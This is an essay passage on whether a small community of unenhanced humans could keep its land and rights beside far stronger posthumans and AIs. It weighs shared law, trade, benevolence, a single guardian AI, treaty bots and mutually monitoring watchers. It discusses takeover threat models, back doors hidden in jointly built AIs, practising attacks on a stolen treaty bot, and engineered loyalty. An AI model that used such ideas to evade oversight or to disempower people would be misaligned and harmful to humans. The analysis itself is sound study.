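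Children would still need to learn about life outside and have a way to ask for help. Douglas thought Wisconsin could consult all its school-age Amish children, since a 1968 survey had found only 256. A valley of twenty thousand people might have about four thousand children. The guardian could arrange for each of them to talk privately once a year with an adult their parents hadn't chosen, and wouldn't need to watch their homes the rest of the time.

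## Why would the strong go on respecting the weak?

Rules about who may leave a protected human community matter only while its stronger neighbours let that community exist. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a similar case, in which rational creatures lived among us but were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. Hume thought the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently. But we would owe them no justice, and they could keep nothing that we wanted, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

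Hume believed that rules of property exist only because they are useful. Like Rawls after him, he thought that justice has no point when one side is too weak to fight back, or when goods are so abundant that anyone who lost something could easily replace it. Posthumans with unlimited resources would therefore owe the valley no justice, but they would also have no reason to seize it. The valley is in danger if posthumans are far stronger than the people living there and still want more resources.

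His own examples are discouraging. He says Europeans' great superiority over American Indians "tempted us to imagine" that Europeans were in this position, and that they then abandoned both justice and humanity. In his view, women did better because, although men could have kept them as slaves by force, women's charm usually broke up the men's alliance. The valley's people might hope for something similar, since many would have children or cousins over the ridge.

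David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) reaches a similar result through bargaining theory. Gauthier treats moral rules as limits that self-interested people would rationally accept because everyone gains when everyone accepts them. They divide the gains so that the largest concession anyone makes, as a share of what that person could have hoped to gain, is as small as possible. They keep the bargain even when cheating would benefit them, because others will cooperate only with people disposed to keep it. Someone who adds nothing to the gains has no place in the bargain. Gauthier accepts that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside such a morality.

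David Gauthier doesn't allow the strong to seize what they like and then bargain from that position. In one of his stories, masters offer to free their slaves if the slaves will go on serving them, which would spare the masters the effort of coercion. Once free, the slaves have no reason to keep serving, so the deal collapses. It collapses because the masters still need the slaves' work, but posthumans who wanted only baseline humans' land would need nothing from them after taking it.

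Many philosophers reject the whole approach. Allen Buchanan, who also denied that any moral status is higher than personhood, argued that people can have rights because of what they are, regardless of what they can contribute or destroy. Brian Barry thought that justice matters most where power is most unequal. They seem right about what posthumans would owe the valley, because a farmer doesn't lose her claim to her home when her neighbours get stronger. But even if Hume and Gauthier are wrong about justice, they could still be right that the strong often ignore claims that nobody can enforce, so the valley needs neighbours with a motive to respect it.

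### Twenty doublings

Suppose the valley and its neighbours start out equally rich, but the neighbours' wealth doubles every year while the valley's stays the same. After 20 years the neighbours are about a million (2²⁰) times as rich as the valley. Leaving the valley alone then costs them about a millionth of all wealth, but taking it has also become easy.

Lanchester's square law, an old and simple model of combat, gives a rough idea of how easily the strong could defeat the weak. When one force destroys another, the square of the winner's remaining force equals the difference between the squares of the original forces. A force of 2 that destroys a force of 1 has √3, or about 1.73, left, so it loses 0.27. Suppose that the valley is land worth one unit, that fighting doesn't damage it, and that each side can field forces worth as much as it owns.

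| Year | Neighbours' wealth (valley = 1) | Valley's share of all wealth | Neighbours' losses in a conquest | Net gain from conquest, as a share of neighbours' wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.27 | 37% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 0.016 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% | 0.0000005 | 0.0001% |

At the start, a war would ruin both sides. A year later, the neighbours could add more than a third to their wealth by winning one. The possible gain, as a share of what they already own, peaks within the first year and then shrinks, though never quite to zero. By year 20 the valley can't deter anyone and has almost nothing worth taking, so even a very weak motive could decide whether the neighbours take it or leave it alone.

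Bostrom and Shulman think a race to grow may be more likely than an early attack, because an overwhelmingly dominant side can coerce the other with little loss, which makes coercion more attractive. In the model, an attacker who waits from year 1 to year 10 avoids 99.8% of her losses, without needing to touch the valley in the meantime. Since most resources lie in space, Bostrom and Shulman would supplement the Outer Space Treaty to reduce the risk of conflict over them. A charter that only fixed the valley's borders would not limit the growth shown in the table.

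The totals also don't show how much an individual could gain. If a million posthumans each owned as much as the valley is worth, any one of them could double her fortune by taking it. The Black Hills were a small part of the United States, but they could make a prospector rich. Posthumans would therefore have to stop each other from taking the valley, as well as refrain from taking it themselves.

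### The law the strong need for themselves

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the strong would keep respecting the weak out of self-interest. His *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) compares living beside far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to sell, so she mostly cares whether the locals will respect her property. If the robots deal with us under the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expects our "retirement income" to buy us a comfortable place from which to watch their world.

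*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a blog post that takes up Hanson's claim, explains why robots might stick to such a law. It describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with anyone whom others try to dominate. To break it, members with most of the group's power would have to change sides at about the same time. Anyone who recruits for such a plot, or hears of it and keeps quiet, risks punishment. A successful plot would also make the next one easier, so many potential plotters have to wonder whether they would be the next victims. This arrangement doesn't require affection for the weak, but it does require many strong agents, with no one of them more powerful than the rest combined.

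Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), applies this reasoning to Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because total expropriation would destroy trust in property and wreck the economy. This partly answers Hume, because a rule that protects the powerless can still be useful to the powerful if they depend on it too.

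Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AIs could respect each other's property and ignore ours. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't conclude that he was a thief who might rob you. The AIs might be able to check each other's honesty by inspecting each other's minds, or jointly build a third AI that they both trust. Humans couldn't take part because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a trap. Yudkowsky and Soares also think a single AI might come to dominate, and it would need no law.

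Assadi accepts that a lone dominant AI would have nobody to fear, but doubts that many AIs would coordinate well enough to be equally safe. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and one party could hide a back door in an AI that several had built together. Parties that are better at coordinating also don't usually rob the others. Amazon, for example, is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet his property is safe from it.

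The strong could more easily limit an exception to the law to hens than to ice-cream sellers. Everyone can see where a rule against robbing humans but not hens stops, but if Amazon could rob the ice-cream seller, every small business would wonder whether it was next. This is awkward for a protected domain like the valley, which has its own boundary and charter, because a posthuman could vote to abolish it without worrying about her own house. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns against any obvious line at which the law could stop applying, and says it would be "terrible" to build one in from the start by giving two groups different laws. Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* advises humans to live intermingled with powerful strangers, under shared institutions that treat both groups alike as far as possible.

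The town could reduce the risk by holding its land under the same law as everyone else, for example in the kind of trust that posthumans use for their own property, with the daughter over the ridge among the beneficiaries. A court that voided the trust would then threaten many other owners. It would also help if people who had stopped at various levels of enhancement had their own domains, because an attack on the least enhanced might then alarm those just above them.

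Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running over a board with the options written on it. They predict that humans would soon hold nearly all the real power. This is a good objection to Inheritance Day, which would give humans almost the whole universe, because the strong would gain so much by ignoring humans' legal title to it. It is a weaker objection to the valley, because a law that reserved only one meadow for the mice might last quite a long time.

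Hanson, Assadi and their critics all write about robots or AIs, but the argument from shared law probably works better for posthumans who began as humans. They would already own property under human law, and there would be many degrees of difference among them. Unless they uploaded, they would find it harder than robots or AIs would to open their minds to inspection, so they would have to judge each other partly by how they treated the weak.

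### What trade can do

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, puts more weight on trade. In its game-theoretic models, today's law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one side does, the other does best by disabling or destroying it, even though the conflict would do great damage. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue for damages, the two sides could make many small trades. Each would then have a reason to keep the peace so that trade could continue.

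Ricardo's law of comparative advantage seems to guarantee that the weaker side will always have something to offer. Eliezer Yudkowsky works through an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, which without trade takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, their working time falls to 25 and 45 hours, even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

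But trade saves Freedonia only one hour. If taking Sylvania's land would save two, Freedonia would do better to take it. Ricardo's law compares trade with no trade, and assumes that both parties go on existing. As Yudkowsky points out, the law didn't save horses from the glue factory once cars replaced them, because their work was no longer always worth the price of their hay.

The valley's position would get worse over time, because better technology would let posthumans do more with its land but wouldn't let a farmer produce more on it. Human-made goods might still sell, but mainly to buyers who grew up with them. A posthuman from the valley might pay a great deal for her grandmother's cheese, while an AI might have no taste for it. Trade therefore probably protects the valley better against posthumans of human origin than against AIs.

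### Is being cheap to spare enough?

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, predicts that superintelligent AIs will probably take nearly everything but still let humanity live well on a tiny part of the universe. Supporting humanity would take so little of their resources that even slight concern for its welfare would be enough. The post suggests that AIs trained on human writing might care about us as much as we would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Few of us would let that civilisation die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources.

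Yudkowsky replies to a cruder version of this argument, which says that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. Earth catches about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's light. If a superintelligence surrounded the sun with solar collectors and left a gap for us, it would give up that fraction of the sun's energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. If he did send it, his wanting to would explain the gift far better than his wealth would.

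*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* accepts that the AIs would have to care about humans at least slightly, so the disagreement is about whether they would. Yudkowsky's argument is much weaker against posthumans who began as humans, because most people who leave the valley would still care about somebody in it. Dan Hendrycks, in *Eigenism* (2026), thinks AIs could form similar attachments. If an AI shared years of private history with a particular person, losing that person would mean losing part of itself, so an attack on humanity would also be an attack on many AIs. But the valley's residents, who may choose to have little to do with AI, would form few of these bonds and would have to rely on their posthuman relatives instead.

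Posthumans could stop caring about their human relatives. IEET's *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* raises the question of whether some posthumans might acceptably "expunge all fellow-feeling for mere humans". Even if nobody did so deliberately, competition might favour the unkind. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, warn that evolutionary pressure would select AIs that spend their resources on reproduction instead of on supporting humans. The speed of this change depends on how much kindness slows a lineage's growth. If a kind lineage fell behind an unkind rival by a millionth each year, it would take about 700,000 years to fall to half the rival's size. At 3% a year, it would take about 23 years.

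Slight benevolence would also begin to protect the valley too late. Suppose its neighbours would give up one part in ten thousand of all wealth to spare it. By the earlier table's arithmetic, sparing it would cost more than that until year 14. Even neighbours willing to give up 5% would find it too expensive until year 5, long after the valley had lost the power to deter them. For several years, neither fear nor mild kindness would protect the valley, so a law or a guardian would have to.

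Slightly kind posthumans might not preserve anything the residents would recognise. Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive, which is less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Someone who wanted humans to survive on as few resources as possible would not leave them a planet. A comment under the forum post suggests using even less, by letting humanity disappear and restarting it later from genetic data and internet archives. The post's own definition of "the future of humanity" need not include any biological humans. Posthumans who cared about the farmers but not about farming might scan them all, give them delightful virtual lives, and build on the fields.

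Bostrom is more hopeful that moral concern will spread. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* points out that Western societies have extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property, and argues that including more people needn't mean excluding others. That history is evidence for his view, but many of those people could strike, fight or withhold taxes, so it doesn't show how far concern would spread without pressure.

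### Setting an example

Posthumans might spare the weak because they expect to be weak themselves one day. Hendrycks argues that an AI which discards a weaker partner shows others that its commitments depend on the balance of power. He adds that "Today's frontier AI is tomorrow's legacy model", so an AI that helps establish a rule against the obsolete may later become its victim. He also imagines future communities that decide which older minds to sustain or revive partly by how those minds treated others.

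A weak motive would be enough. Suppose a posthuman society sees a 1% chance that a successor will surpass it and be able to take everything it has. Suppose also that sparing the valley would raise the chance that the successor shows mercy by a hundredth of a percentage point. Multiplying the two gives an expected benefit of a millionth of the society's wealth, about what the valley costs in year 20. By year 30 the benefit would be a thousand times the cost.

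Yet the posthumans might run out of successors to fear. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that superintelligence will reach the limits of technology long before it fills the reachable universe, so that when civilisations meet at their borders, neither has a technological advantage. If everyone could see which generation would be the last to surpass its predecessors, that generation would not have this reason to spare anyone. The generation before it would therefore expect no mercy and gain nothing by setting an example of it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, back to the first. In practice, nobody may know which generation is last, which could preserve the motive for a long time.

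Successors might also learn a different lesson from the example. They could decide that posthumans had spared the valley out of sentiment, or that mercy towards baseline humans implies nothing about mercy towards posthumans. When the stakes are a millionth, remote dangers count as much as remote benefits. Even a tiny chance that the valley would one day build something that threatened its neighbours could outweigh the value of the example. The neighbours might then preserve the valley but watch every workshop in it.

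Some writers add that stronger observers may already exist. Hendrycks suggests that an AI can't rule out being in a simulation built to test whether it deserves more resources. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* thinks AIs might preserve humans to show possible aliens or the simulation's owners that AIs can be trusted.

The possibility that observers are watching is a poor foundation for a settlement, because nobody knows what they would want. An observer who cared only about total well-being might prefer that the valley's resources go to super-beneficiaries, who would gain more well-being from them. The idea applies to posthumans of human origin as much as to AIs. Most of the Europeans who conquered the Americas believed that a just God was watching them, and that belief did not prevent the conquest.

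### Losing the valley without a theft

Baseline humans could also lose their position even if everyone respected their property. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, consumers, soldiers and taxpayers. Once AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens' consent, and the same might be true of a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies.

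People could lose control even if no AI seeks power. A firm replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have, and a government supports the industry that pays for its hospitals. Each change makes the next one easier, because wealth from AI pays for lobbying and AI-made culture shapes what voters find normal. People might find it hard to tell when they lost control, or to get it back. AI could also help them notice the problem and defend their interests, but they would still need institutions that listened to them.

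The valley is better placed than a modern city because it grows its own food, but it still depends on outside courts and on rules that posthumans may write for their own purposes. In the earlier example, posthumans could produce 50 units on land where the residents produce 1. If a buyer would pay 50 for that land, an ordinary tax of 1% a year on land values would cost the residents half of what they produce. They might have to sell, even if the tax wasn't aimed at them.

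In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson treats such losses as a standard worry about richer neighbours. If others get rich faster than you do, their descendants may outbid yours for scarce things such as houses with a sea view. His remedy is to save a little now and have secure property rights later. If the valley had invested 1% of its initial wealth in its neighbours' economy, and the investment had doubled every year, it would own about 1% of all wealth after 20 years instead of a millionth. Baseline humans can therefore share in the growth without changing their bodies or minds.

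With that much money, they could pay any likely tax and endow their clinic many times over. But sparing them would then cost the neighbours 10,000 times as much, so slight benevolence might no longer be enough to protect them. The residents should therefore save a lot if they expect the law to hold, but they may be safer owning little if they expect to depend on kindness.

### Would one side attack the other?

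The lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi predicted in 2002 that posthumans and ordinary humans might try to destroy each other. In a passage Bostrom quotes, they write that posthumans would probably see ordinary humans "as inferior, even savages, and fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans might see this coming and strike first. They wanted the world to treat human cloning and all inheritable genetic modification as crimes against humanity, to make a posthuman species less likely to arise.

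Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* argues that some group could always decide to enslave or slaughter another, and that modern societies have laws and institutions to prevent it. These work even though citizens differ greatly in strength, health and intelligence. He also doubts that enhancement would produce two separate species, and expects a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with unmodified people. He notes that the tallest 90% of the population don't gang up on the shortest 10% today, although in principle they could.

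The height example works partly because being slightly taller makes nobody much safer. If the tallest 90% killed the rest, the shortest tenth of the survivors would have good reason to worry. Short people also have tall brothers and friends. A gradual spread of enhancement would have both features, so Bostrom's reply is persuasive for the early stages. It is less persuasive for the valley, which gathers the least enhanced people in one place and gives them a legal label.

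The danger of a first strike would also come early. In the growth model, baseline humans can do serious damage only at the very beginning, when a war would ruin them too. They might still start one if they were sure their neighbours would attack later. Believable guarantees for both sides would therefore do more to prevent a first strike than any assurance that posthumans will be kind. Those guarantees would have to exist before the gap in power opened.

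Bostrom treats very large gaps in power separately. He thinks anyone planning to create, or become, a being that could take over the planet would have to ensure that it had humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies. A programmer, for example, should have to make a strong case for safety before launching a superintelligence. This argument relies on benevolence instead of institutions, and someone has to check for that benevolence in advance. The check is easier to time for an AI, which has a launch date, than for a person who changes a little every year.

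## Could a guardian or a binding treaty enforce the settlement for good?

Checking that a new mind is kind before it becomes powerful might work, but for the settlement to last, the check would have to work for every mind that anyone ever builds or becomes. Most proposals therefore add an enforcer, which has to hold powerful minds to the rules whether or not they are kind.

### How small must the risk be?

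If the chance that someone fatally breaches the settlement is 0.1% a year, which would be a good record for a human government, the settlement has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of surviving 1,000 years. The yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 95,000 for it to have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

| Yearly risk | Survives 80 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
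| 1% | 45% | 0.004% | About 0 |
| 0.1% | 92% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 95,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Fast minds make it hard to keep the settlement going for even eighty years. The 800 upheavals that a resident might have to survive by the age of eighty come to ten a year. If each had a 1% chance of destroying the settlement, it would have about a 0.03% chance of lasting until a baby born in the valley turned eighty. To raise that to 90%, the chance of failure in each upheaval would have to be below about 1 in 7,600. The true rate of upheavals might be lower than ten a year, because a war over asteroids can't go faster than the ships, though a coup inside a computer wouldn't be limited in this way.

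A guardian or treaty that faces a constant risk of failure will eventually fail, however small the risk, but one whose risk keeps falling might last for good. If the risk were 0.1% a year for the first century and then halved every century, the chance of survival would never drop below about 82%. So whether an enforcer gets safer with age matters more than how safe it is in its first decade.

### One guardian for the whole Solar System

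The most thorough design puts a single AI in charge of matter itself. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) calls it the Sysop, after the system operator who runs a shared computer. It would be "one underlying operating system for the Solar System", and later for all inhabited space. Communities could live by their own rules, but the Sysop would step in if anyone tried to create and abuse a conscious being. Most people might never notice it. A man could do what he liked with the matter he owned, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the attempt would fail.

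Yudkowsky argues for a single enforcer by criticising Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. In the novel, most people are uploads who live in many independent "polises", and a few unmodified humans remain on Earth. Everyone is at peace, but Egan doesn't explain why. Yudkowsky thinks the peace wouldn't last. If every new superintelligence founded its own polis, an aggressor would eventually appear and destroy everyone who wasn't already behind impregnable defences. He compares this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new superintelligence had a 1 in 52 chance of being an aggressor, there would probably be one among the first thirty-six. The valley has no such defences, so it would be among the first places destroyed.

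If every polis could instead make itself impregnable, a cruel ruler could torture trillions of minds inside his own, and nobody could stop him. Nobody could enforce the right of exit either, including for children in the valley.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* describes a future that includes baseline humans, whom it calls "pedestrians". They are slow and get rained on, but nobody may run them over. Everyone could either upload and receive an equal share of the Solar System or stay on Earth, and could take some time on Earth to decide. Yudkowsky suggests that it would be fair to leave Earth to the pedestrians if their share of humanity were at least as large as Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. Because the sun is so heavy, that share is only about 1 in 333,000, or eighteen thousand of the six billion people alive when he wrote, so the valley's twenty thousand residents would have met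 the threshold.

The Sysop would remain unobtrusively present there to stop anyone from assimilating the other residents or building an AI to torment. Nobody could overpower it or vote it out. The AI, rather than its programmers, would decide whether to take on this role, and would do so only if it predicted good results. It should decline, for example, if it found evidence that no single entity can be trusted with so much power.

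Yudkowsky thinks people fear concentrated power because evolution made humans prone to abuse it, and that a designed mind needn't share this weakness. That may be right, but an incorruptible guardian can still be mistaken. Yudkowsky writes that he has never heard a good argument that pain and death are good things, and that the AI would need enough philosophy to decide whether he is wrong, the Luddites are wrong, or such decisions belong to individuals. The valley survives only if the AI decides that they belong to individuals. A Sysop that decided no informed person would accept ageing could cure everyone of it within hours, and anyone who objected would have nobody to appeal to.

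Most of the risk in this design therefore comes at the start. If the builders have a 90% chance of giving the Sysop the right aims, and it can preserve them, the settlement has a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost the same chance of lasting a million. No other design gets safer so quickly, but in the other 10% of cases the builders have no second chance to get the aims right.

Yudkowsky later became less sure of the rule his Sysop was to enforce. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he describes himself as a former "protected memory" libertarian, who would have ruled out even the smallest touch without consent. One of his doubts was that a six-month-old doesn't want to become an adult, so an AI that served each infant's own wishes might turn it into something its parents wouldn't recognise. By then he wanted the first powerful AI to work out what humanity would want if people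 "knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, and to base the rules on the answer.

This could go badly for the valley, because a farmer who knew far more and thought far faster would be well on the way to becoming posthuman, and might vote to abolish farming. Yudkowsky partly guards against this by giving a conclusion less weight the harder it would be to explain to the person as she is now, and by treating such wishes more as warnings than as instructions. An AI that followed this advice would be quicker to forbid the conquest of the valley than to order its improvement. But in the same essay he demoted these safeguards to optional extras, because they might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to correct.

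### Machines that keep a treaty

A treaty bot has a narrower job than the Sysop because it enforces only one agreement. Bostrom and Shulman think it would need at least human-level intelligence for many purposes. It could then apply terms that depend on judgement, such as "Do not manipulate the valley's residents", which ordinary contracts handle badly. Exact copies of a mind committed to the task could enforce the treaty indefinitely, though Bostrom and Shulman warn that the same method could preserve a tyranny.

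Baseline humans would have to understand what a treaty bot would do before agreeing to it. The two sides could build the bot together and make its workings transparent to both, but this fails if a posthuman can hide a flaw that no baseline human would find. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less capable side could design the bot, and the more capable side could inspect and accept it. The posthumans then couldn't hide a flaw in the design, since they would only be checking it. But baseline humans would have to design a machine that could police minds much cleverer than their own. They could do that, if at all, only while the gap in ability was small, so the bot would have to be built before anyone seemed to need it.

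If the farmers missed that chance, they could ask several rival posthuman groups to examine a bot another group had designed, and pay whoever found a flaw. The farmers could do this without understanding the bot, but it would work only if the rivals wanted the payment more than a share of the valley.

A sound treaty bot could still fall behind. Suppose the parties make it ten times as strong as the valley's neighbours, whose strength then doubles every year. If the bot doesn't grow, they will overtake it in the fourth year. The treaty would have to give it a growing income, perhaps from a tax on the neighbours' growth, and let it become more intelligent. But the bot may not keep its original aims if it redesigns itself, and if it never changes, it will eventually face attacks its makers couldn't imagine. The parties could approve each new version, but after enough versions the valley's residents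 would be approving whatever their neighbours recommended.

An attacker who hacked an army of digital soldiers could take control of it instead of just destroying it, as she would a human army. Anyone who stole a copy of the treaty bot could practise attacking it in private and then attack all the others at once. Punishment might not deter attackers, because a group could use minds built to be willing to sacrifice themselves for its cause. Bostrom and Shulman suggest directing sanctions at the group's goals or at whoever made such minds. This requires knowing who was responsible, and they are unsure whether cyberattacks will become easier or harder to trace. They would also put any autonomous AI security force under the joint control of several groups in society, so that none could use it for a coup.

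### A majority made to agree

A settlement would need less force if most of its members wanted to keep it. Shulman and Bostrom's supermajority of contented digital minds would vote to uphold the valley's rights and build the same commitment into the next generation. This arrangement would control laws, elections and the character of new minds. Only the loyal minds themselves, or anyone who gained control of how their successors were made, could change it.

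Small errors in passing on loyalty would add up quickly. Suppose all digital minds start out loyal, a new generation replaces the old one every month, and one loyal mind in a thousand fails to pass on the commitment. If lost loyalty never returns, the loyal share falls below two-thirds after 34 years and below half after 58. Exact copying would stop the drift, but a population that never changed might lose out to rivals that kept improving.

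The moral objection to engineering loyalty, in children or in digital minds, is that the method bypasses their minds. Parents already try to teach respect for the existing order, but a child can argue with them. When an engineer sets a child's inclinations before birth, the child is not yet able to object.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that a programmer has to choose some preferences or other. They also say that engineered loyalty could harm a human in ways it needn't harm a digital mind. A human might have deeper wishes that conflict with the loyalty, and spend her life feeling guilty or thwarted. Designers might be able to make a digital mind more unified, or give it a concern for the "legacy" humans light enough not to interfere with the rest of its life.

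This is a fair reply to the worry that the minds would suffer, but it doesn't answer the objection to the method. Bostrom and Shulman themselves say in their *Propositions* that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered it, and they warn against early changes that remove the will to reverse them. A mind that starts out fond of farmers but can reconsider is much less objectionable than one that can't. But it is also less dependable, so the builders can make the valley safer only by making the mind less able to reconsider, which strengthens the objection.

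### Watchers that watch each other

Peterson and colleagues favour the active shield that Drexler proposed in 1986 instead of a single guardian, even a benevolent one. The shield would be a network of automatic devices that detect an attack and physically stop it. Each device would also monitor the others and act at once against any that malfunctioned. The design would be public, and all the parties would deploy it simultaneously. Together the devices would have "an effective monopoly of force", so the shield would resemble a Sysop that nobody owned outright.

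Constant watching could itself become oppressive. Peterson and colleagues would have the devices reveal what they observe to humans only if something triggers a tripwire that the parties agreed on in advance. They cite ThinThread, an early experimental surveillance programme that William Binney started at the US National Security Agency. It kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to connect the target with serious crime. The programme ended just before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and a similar system without those protections eventually replaced it. Anyone who can update the devices could likewise remove their safeguards while keeping the surveillance.

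Having many watchers protects the shield against independent failures. If each of 101 watchers had an independent 10% chance of going wrong, the chance of a majority failing would be less than one in a billion trillion. But if they all ran the same software, and it had a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw, the chance of failure would be at least 1%. Different people would therefore have to design the watchers in different ways, which is expensive and makes the system harder to understand.

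Peterson and colleagues also rely on software that has been mathematically proved secure. Their best example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which withstood a staged attack that no other software had survived. A sound proof holds however clever the attacker is. This could help the valley a great deal, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Posthumans could write the shield's software and prove that it worked, and a schoolteacher in the valley could check the proof with a simple program that she understood line by line. That would partly solve the problem of hidden flaws in treaty bots.

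The proof assumes that the hardware does what its designers intended, but a manufacturer could have added a trap door. Peterson and colleagues think randomising each chip's layout could defeat this, but it would make the chips at least ten times slower, and they say the market already resists security measures that cost an extra 3%. A proof also shows only that software meets its specification. The parties could probably specify that no machine may cross the valley's boundary without permission. Nobody knows how to specify manipulation that precisely, so a provable shield could keep out an army but could not stop posthumans from manipulating the people inside.

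Deploying the shield may be the most dangerous part. People could design and simulate it long before they could build it, so everyone would expect it. The first party able to build it might attack before the others caught up, and even parties that wanted peace might strike first out of fear. Peterson and colleagues call this a "Hobbesian Trap" and see no simple answer.

They find the US Constitution somewhat encouraging, since its framers aimed to prevent tyranny more than to produce the best possible government. They think its division of powers stayed mostly intact for the first 150 years, and that gridlock was an acceptable drawback. But Congress took the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1877, when the Constitution was less than ninety years old and all its checks and balances were in force, because the Sioux held none of those checks. If the valley relied on a divided guardian, it would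 need to hold some of the checks itself.

| Design | What it controls | Who can change it | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Matter and computing everywhere | Only the Sysop | Its builders give it the wrong aims |
| Treaty bot | Compliance with one agreement | The parties jointly | It has a hidden flaw, or the parties outgrow it |
| Engineered majority | Laws, votes and the design of new minds | The majority and whoever makes its successors | Loyalty drifts, or rivals outgrow it |
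| Active shield | Physical attacks | The parties that run the watchers | Someone strikes before it is ready, or the watchers share a flaw |

### Who may change the rules?

The valley would be safest from its neighbours if nobody could change the rules. But the founders would make mistakes, and perfect enforcement would preserve them. If they wrote the treaty while most people still thought of uploads as property, the enslavement of uploads could become permanent. Lesser errors, such as the 1950 cut-off in the Amish tax exemption, would last too, and a fixed order could contain many of them.

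Yudkowsky would leave a bill of rights out of the AI's starting rules because any mistakes in it would be permanent. He writes that if he set down ten rights, "I would get at least three Wrong." Humanity as a whole could later decide to adopt absolute individual rights, he argues, but if an AI began with them, no collective decision could ever remove them. He would therefore start with the collective process.

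One of Yudkowsky's correspondents objected that 80% of humanity might then vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Yudkowsky accepts that this could happen. The only safeguard he offers is a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could switch the AI off before it started. He guesses that humanity would first adopt a bill of rights, perhaps one that bound all later generations. Relying on that guess is a reasonable gamble for someone who expects to be in the majority, but baseline humans would be a tiny minority. Flawed but permanent rights might serve them better than rights that others could improve or repeal.

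It may also be impossible to stop a determined majority from changing the rules. The people who built Ethereum, a network that runs programs on a shared ledger, meant its code to be final. In 2016 hackers used a flaw in one program to take about $60 million, and the network adopted a new version of the ledger in which the theft had never happened. Peterson and colleagues call this "a terrible precedent". The change helped the victims, but participants who can change the ledger to reverse a theft could also change it to commit one.

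A compromise is to allow amendments only with the valley's consent. The Sioux treaty had a rule like this, and it failed because nobody enforced it. Even with a reliable guardian, the valley could lose its land by agreeing once, however many times it had refused before. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of agreeing to give up its protection. The chance that all of them refuse for forty generations, or about a thousand years, is only 13%. If two successive generations had to agree, and they decided independently, the chance of keeping the protection for that long would be about 91%.

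That delay would burden the valley's posthuman neighbours. A generation in the valley lasts about 25 years, which is 25,000 years for a mind that lives a thousand times faster. That is longer than humans have farmed. If posthumans needed a change urgently, they would have a strong motive to get around the rule.

Making few terms permanent would help. Bostrom and Shulman would avoid making many specific permanent choices early, to leave room for careful reflection. The right of exit is a good candidate for a permanent term because it limits the harm from other mistakes by letting people leave. The valley's veto over its own land is another. The parties could amend the rest as they learned more, including the definitions that the founders were most likely to get wrong.

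### Keeping the gap small

All of these designs get harder to build or maintain as the strong pull further ahead, so another approach is to limit how far ahead they can get. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something like this for AI on November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The statement argues that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If that is right, it counts against the Sysop even when its builders succeed.

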